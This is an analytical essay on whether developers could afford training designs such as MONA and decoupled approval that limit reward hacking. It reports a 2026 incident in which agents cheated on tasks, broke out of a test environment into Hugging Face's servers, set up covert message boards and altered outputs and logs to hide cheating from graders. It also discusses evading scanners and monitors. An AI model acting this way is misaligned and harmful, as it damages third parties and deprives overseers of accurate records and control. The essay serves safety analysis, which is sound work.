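Language models can now do much of this judging. In MONA's programming task, a frozen copy of the publicly available version of Gemini 1.5 Flash rated the agent's tests. It was instructed to identify each test's input, work out the correct output step by step and compare it with the test's output. A test scored 1 if its input was valid and its output correct, 0.3 if only one of these was true, and 0 otherwise.

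Most developers could not have asked people to do this much work. If each batch of 16 contained new episodes, 500 training steps would involve up to 80,000 tests. At one minute per test, a person would need about eight months of full-time work to check them all.

A cheap judge can still be biased, especially if its error rate depends on the work's difficulty. For example, a model might recognise 99% of correct trivial tests but only 80% of correct demanding ones, because the right outputs for demanding tests are harder to work out. If it scores the rest as wrong tests with valid inputs, the trivial tests average 0.993 and the demanding ones 0.86. Training would then favour trivial tests, even though the agent gains nothing from passing them later. The MONA agent's tests remained varied, so this bias was probably small in that experiment.

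AI judges can also be misled by false claims they cannot check. In the shopping experiment, the judge model had about ten times as many parameters as the chatbot but still gave high ratings to misleading conversations, because it rated them from the position of a user who couldn't see the product data.

Zhu and colleagues' results suggest that detailed feedback helps most when it is accurate. A developer can measure a judge's accuracy before relying on it by having experts carefully re-mark a random sample of its ratings. With 400 re-marked steps, the estimated error rate would be within about 5 percentage points of the true one. But an average error rate can hide errors that favour particular actions, so some checks should compare the ratings of alternative actions in the same situation, where a small difference decides what the agent learns.

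## Whether developers could afford these designs

Running an AI judge on every step takes computing power, and checking its ratings takes expert time. A rival that scores agents by running tests on their finished work avoids both expenses. Whether a developer could afford a safer design depends on how much more it costs than such tests, and on how much the cheaper method's failures cost.

### How developers train agents in 2026

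*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes three sources of feedback for language models. People compare replies, and a reward model learns to predict which ones they prefer. AI judges can replace the people. For mathematics and programming, a program checks the final answer, for example by running unit tests on the code. This check ignores the steps that led to the answer, so a lucky guess earns the same reward as a sound solution.

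In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test, OpenAI's agents escaped from an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI then examined how it had trained them. Its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) gives an unusually detailed picture of that training, in which agents carry out tasks with a command line, a browser and other tools. One agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original, using a tool that compared the two programs' outputs. Another had to publish a post whose "updated" time matched a given value. Both produced the required result by breaking into parts of the environment they weren't supposed to reach, and earned a reward for it.

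OpenAI writes that these rewards reinforced the break-ins, as one would expect from training with a long optimization horizon.

OpenAI also uses language models as graders. They read the record of an episode and produce scores that help determine the reward, as Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* explains. In its account, OpenAI does not say how much of its training relies on graders and how much on automatic checks.

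No developer is publicly known to use a counterfactual oracle, decoupled approval or MONA in a production system. Developers disclose little about their training, so private use is possible. After the accident, OpenAI listed seven changes to its reinforcement learning, none of which was the adoption of one of these designs. The changes included wider use of reward models that discourage unsafe behaviour and clear thresholds for intervening in a run.

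### Why the price might be too high

David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project, and Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, raise the broadest objection in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). They argue that having people rate an agent's actions before the consequences are known, which they call prejudgement, usually limits performance, because the agent can't discover strategies that its raters fail to appreciate. They would rather use measured consequences, such as exam results for a system that teaches Spanish. One of their examples is AlphaProof, which started from about 100,000 proofs written by people and generated about 100 million more using a program that checks proofs.

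This objection applies to MONA and decoupled approval, but not to the counterfactual oracle, whose scores can come from real events. The ceiling may also be higher than the raters' ability, since most of the Bowling agents in Warnell and colleagues' experiment outplayed their trainers. AlphaProof is a favourable example for Silver and Sutton because a proof checker is very hard to fool. A developer with a checker that reliable would gain little safety by restricting feedback.

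In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese AI company DeepSeek trained a model by checking its final answers, and the model's accuracy on a mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. DeepSeek had also tried reward models that score each step of a solution, but reported more practical problems with them. It was hard to define a step in general reasoning and to tell whether a given step was right. AI judges were unreliable at checking steps, and human labelling was too slow to scale up. The model being trained also learned to exploit the reward model, and retraining the reward model took more computing power.

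A MONA developer would need the same kind of judge and meet the same difficulties. However, DeepSeek worked on problems whose answers a program could check, where step-by-step judgement helps least. It also trained a model that answered in text, and OpenAI found that an agent with a command line has many more ways to exploit an automatic check.

Richard Ngo, who also worked on the decoupled approval paper, doubted that myopic training was worth its price. In *Arguments against myopic training* (2020), he pointed out that for any approval an overseer gives, some reward function would lead ordinary training to the same best policy. If A(s, a) is the approval of action a in situation s, this reward does it:

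r(s, a) = A(s, a) − γ × E[the highest approval available in the next situation]

For example, an assistant might either book a trip at once or ask about dates first. Booking has an approval of 7 and ends the task. Asking has an approval of 8, and the best next action also has an approval of 8. Without discounting, booking earns a reward of 7, while asking earns 0 and the best next action earns 8. Ordinary training and myopic training both favour asking. Ngo concluded that a myopically trained agent has just as much reason to think about long-term consequences as an ordinarily trained one, and that its overseer has the harder job of predicting them.

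The equivalence no longer holds when an agent can corrupt later ratings. Suppose a third action has an approval of 6, leads to a situation where the best action also has an approval of 6, and makes the next rating 3 points too high. Ordinary training gives this action a score of 9, so the agent learns to prefer it to asking, while myopic training still gives it a 6.

Ngo also thought an agent was unlikely to tamper seriously with its reward by accident. If it tampered deliberately, the developer's real problem would be its intention to tamper, which myopic training might do little to prevent. OpenAI's findings partly support him. The agent that copied the library considered in its reasoning whether this was allowed, then went ahead. But the reward it received made such behaviour more likely in later episodes, which myopic training is meant to prevent.

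Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, discussed a related scheme in *Thoughts on "Process-Based Supervision"* (2023). A system works in isolation for a while, and a supervisor judges its output before the output has any effect. Byrnes accepted that this could keep developers from accidentally rewarding dangerous behaviour, but he worried that it would make systems less capable. In research and engineering, for example, people often find out whether an idea is good only by trying it.

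### Which rival to compare with

In REALab, DA-PG fell 7% short of an agent that received the true reward through a secure channel. Developers whose feedback can be corrupted have no such channel, so that agent isn't an option for them. DA-PG far outperformed the unprotected agent, so by that comparison the safer design doesn't reduce performance.

But a competent rival wouldn't leave its agents unprotected. OpenAI writes that it has patched the vast majority of the reward hacks it has observed. A developer considering one of these designs should therefore compare it with ordinary training plus patches and monitoring. REALab included a simple defence of this kind, a tampering detector, which the agent learned to evade. Nobody appears to have compared any of the three designs with the much more elaborate defences used on language models in 2026.

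Such a comparison would have to measure performance on the intended task, because a team can patch only the hacks it finds, and the hacks it misses raise the observed reward.

### Using the designs only where they matter most

A developer could limit the expense by using a design for only some tasks. If the design tripled the cost of training and the developer used it for a tenth of all tasks, the total cost would rise by 20%. The developer could reserve it for tasks where a hidden failure would be serious, such as running a company's security systems, and train agents on puzzles the ordinary way.

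This works only if habits stay with the tasks where they were learned, but one model usually learns from all the tasks. OpenAI trains its agents to work together through an official collaboration tool. In rare cases, agents without the tool found their own ways to communicate, and OpenAI believes they had generalized from that training. Wang and colleagues cite evidence that reward hacking spreads similarly, and that a model trained on harmless-looking shortcuts can go on to more serious deception. A model that learned to hack its puzzles might therefore bring the habit to its security work.

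Intermediate horizons are another compromise. Suppose a programming agent works for 40 turns, and training rewards each action for its results within the next five. If the agent edits a file and runs the tests three turns later, the test result still affects the edit's reward, so the overseer has to predict only the effects that come after the five turns. But the agent can also learn any hack that takes five turns or fewer, and as agents improve they may need fewer turns for the same hack. Farquhar and colleagues warn that for systems far beyond human ability, a safe step might have to be very short, and that nobody knows how short.

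### When MONA's designers would use it

In early 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised developers not to train their current systems with MONA. They thought those systems were too weak, and the stakes of using them too low, to justify the loss of performance. They recommended better monitoring and detection first, because developers could probably still find and patch reward hacks before the hacks caused catastrophic harm.

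They expect this to change when important hacks go undetected or developers can no longer patch them. For instance, an agent might be spread over too many computers to fix, or it might resist being fixed. They treat signs that a model could copy itself as a reason to assume that some hacks will go undetected. They write that MONA may then be necessary, though not sufficient.

Farquhar and colleagues also describe a case where MONA may be worth using sooner. Suppose an agent learns to make money on a computer and discovers that it can send ransomware by email. A simple scanner catches the malicious code. If the developer uses the scanner's alarms as a penalty in ordinary training, the agent may learn to compress the code so that the scanner misses it. Under MONA, compressing the code earns no extra reward unless the overseer sees some use in it. They compare training against a weak monitor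 to treating an infection with a weak antibiotic, which leaves the resistant bacteria alive. A developer who can't tolerate even a few disguised failures, and doesn't trust the monitor to catch them all, may need MONA.

The events of 2026 bring these conditions closer to being met. OpenAI's agents used a software package server as a message board. OpenAI rebuilt the server in early July, which wiped the board, but within days the agents had found a new weakness and set up another board. Agents also tried to hide cheating from the automatic graders by altering their outputs and message logs. The failure was still detectable, because OpenAI found no case in which these attempts changed the records its graders and monitors saw, and its improved monitors picked up the behaviour in old records. But OpenAI hadn't run those monitors on the test, and the agents broke into another company's systems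 before anyone stopped them.

### Firms that already pay for randomized data

Some businesses already randomize what they do to get trustworthy data. Bing lost no measurable revenue when it randomly varied an advertising threshold, a case Bottou and colleagues studied. Advertisers go further to learn whether a campaign works. They withhold the advertisement from a randomly chosen control group and compare sales.

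A control group is similar to an erasure. Suppose a campaign raises average spending from $10 to $10.50 per person, and the advertiser withholds it from 1% of a million people. The advertiser gives up about $5,000 of a possible $500,000 in added sales, but learns what customers do when they don't see the advertisement, much as an oracle's scorer measures what happens when nobody reads the answer.

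Low rates of erasure should therefore be acceptable to businesses that give a great many answers, each worth little. But losing a medical forecast might harm someone, unlike losing an advertisement. Advertisers also get their money back, because they can use the data to decide which campaigns to drop. An oracle developer who already had good forecasts would be spending money mostly on safety, which may never increase revenue.

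This practice says little about MONA or decoupled approval, because a random draw reduces neither the overseer's work nor the overseer's mistakes.

### What graders are allowed to see

Developers also restrict feedback so that a model's reasoning stays readable. Models write out a chain of thought before they answer, and monitors read it for signs of cheating. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) explains that this reasoning may reveal things that training rewards the model for keeping out of its answers, such as an intention to misbehave. If graders scored the reasoning too, the model might learn to keep these things out of its reasoning as well.

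OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, gives guidelines for reinforcement learning. One is that automated graders should not see the model's step-by-step reasoning, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. Practice has fallen short of this recommendation, as graders saw the reasoning by accident in some training runs. OpenAI analyzed those runs for damage to monitoring, and Redwood Research reviewed the analysis and mostly agreed with it.

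Like the three designs, the restriction deliberately withholds information from the feedback. A grader that sees only the finished library can't detect whether the agent wrote it or copied it, even if the agent's reasoning describes the copying. The developer has to pay for a separate monitor to catch this, then decide how to respond without using the monitor's findings as a reward.

OpenAI's guideline removes much less information from training than MONA does. The final result still determines the reward, and the reward still strengthens whatever reasoning came before it. The guideline is therefore evidence that a leading developer will give up some information to protect its monitoring, but not that it would give up learning from results, which account for far more of an agent's training.

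Monitoring can also reduce performance for a given amount of computing power. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* describes a smaller model that matches a larger one by reasoning for longer. The smaller model is easier to monitor but uses more computing power, which OpenAI calls a monitorability tax. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes another restriction. The company considers it responsible to train its most advanced models without live internet access.

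### What reward hacking cost OpenAI

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) names attempts to cheat as a primary driver of the break-in. The agents were looking online for solutions to their test. They ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. Its largest planned run was still on hold on 26 August, and it had moved staff to security, safety and alignment work. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI also delayed its next model, Astra. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), expanded monitoring increased the computing power needed to run the monitored models by an estimated 20%. In November,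 OpenAI was still holding back another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, and wrote that its new requirements slow down releases.

Reward hacking caused only part of this. OpenAI also paused because Astra might have dangerous hacking abilities, and the company would have needed stronger security for such a model even if no agent had cheated. The break-in also depended on unknown flaws in other companies' software and on warnings that OpenAI failed to follow up. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes another pause that summer, when the company suspended internal access to a model built for long tasks after it failed in ways that earlier tests had missed.

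OpenAI has described the penalty as significant but has not quantified it. As a rough illustration, suppose a model takes 26 weeks to train and test, and ordinary training has a 50% chance of causing an incident that stops work for two weeks. The expected delay is one week, or about 4% of the schedule. A safer design that removed the risk would save time only if it lengthened the schedule by less than that. If an incident stopped work for eight weeks, the limit would be about 15%.

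MONA might well cost more than 4%, and perhaps more than 15%, if every step of every task needed careful judgement. But the calculation leaves out harm to others. Hugging Face's expense in dealing with the intrusion doesn't appear in OpenAI's schedule. A developer that considers only its own delays will therefore spend less on prevention than the total damage would justify.

### Whether the designs would have prevented the break-in

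Erasure would not have helped, because an automatic scorer gave the reward. The agent that copied the library would have scored just as well if nobody had read its code. It would also be hard to keep an agent with a command line from reaching the scorer.

Decoupled approval might have dealt with some of the tampering. During the test, agents injected malicious code into the environment where the evaluator ran. If an attack like that raised every later rating by the same amount, its effect would cancel out on average. But many of the attempts were meant to make the agent's own cheating look honest. Such an attack favours queries about the agent's own conduct, which violates the assumption behind the proof. Copying the library didn't corrupt the score, because the agent's program really did match the original and the fault lay in what the developer had chosen to measure.

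MONA is better suited to this failure. To copy the library, the agent had to find a flaw in the testing tool, write files into the place that held the original, read the program and submit it. With a one-turn horizon, the reward for a matching program would train only the submission. The overseer's approval would train the earlier turns, and the overseer would have no reason to approve of writing files there.

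The agent might still carry out the whole hack in a single command, which would make it one step long. MONA would also still reward an agent for submitting a copied program once it had one. Overseers would have to decide which shortcuts to allow, and OpenAI notes that this line is hard to draw during training because developers sometimes want an agent to find a hidden shortcut. Stricter overseers would block more hacks but lose some of those useful discoveries.

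The break-in happened during a test, so a different training method could have prevented it only by changing the habits the agents brought to it. OpenAI identifies other causes besides reward hacking. No model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. The agents rarely gave up. Most had already cheated to get the answer they needed, but they believed the scorer would also check how they got it. The scorer made no such check, so days of further attacks could not have improved their results. Farquhar and colleagues also acknowledge that a model may pursue a long reward hack even when its training gave it no incentive to.

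Easier measures would have helped a great deal. In OpenAI's preliminary experiments, giving the agents the instructions and software that its customers' products use reduced their tendency to attack infrastructure more than 100-fold. The company also found that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. A developer who can get this much from better instructions and monitoring has little commercial reason to adopt a new training method. But these measures act on a model that has already learned to hack, and they don't change the reward that trained it to do so.

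OpenAI is also changing its rewards by expanding its use of graders that judge how an agent did a task as well as whether it succeeded, and that reward an agent for reporting a broken task or stopping safely. This should help with impossible tasks, where an agent previously got no reward for giving up. But the approach is closer to ordinary training than to MONA, and feedback on each step was not enough to prevent hacking in MONA's experiments. Farquhar and colleagues advise against combining a monitor-like reward with a full horizon unless the developer can accept that the model may learn to encode its reasoning.

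Outsiders may be able to check how well the new rewards work. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, will spend four months at OpenAI and publish its findings. One of the claims it will assess is that training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions.

OpenAI already runs monitors that examine the reasoning and tool use of its most capable models in training, which could make MONA cheaper to try. A judge for foresight approval would read much the same material, so part of its cost is already in the 20%. But the judge's job would be harder. A monitor only has to detect that an agent is breaking into a server, while the judge would also have to predict which of two harmless edits to a program is more likely to help later.

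Competition could still keep developers from using MONA even if its losses in learning speed and performance were smaller. OpenAI has said that its own pauses hurt it competitively and argued that a company that holds back alone can lose ground, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of a company post. OpenAI proposes that developers adopt the same safety requirements. If they all had to use short horizons for the same dangerous tasks, none would fall behind the others by doing so. They would all still give up any gains their overseers failed to foresee, but a developer outside the agreement would not.
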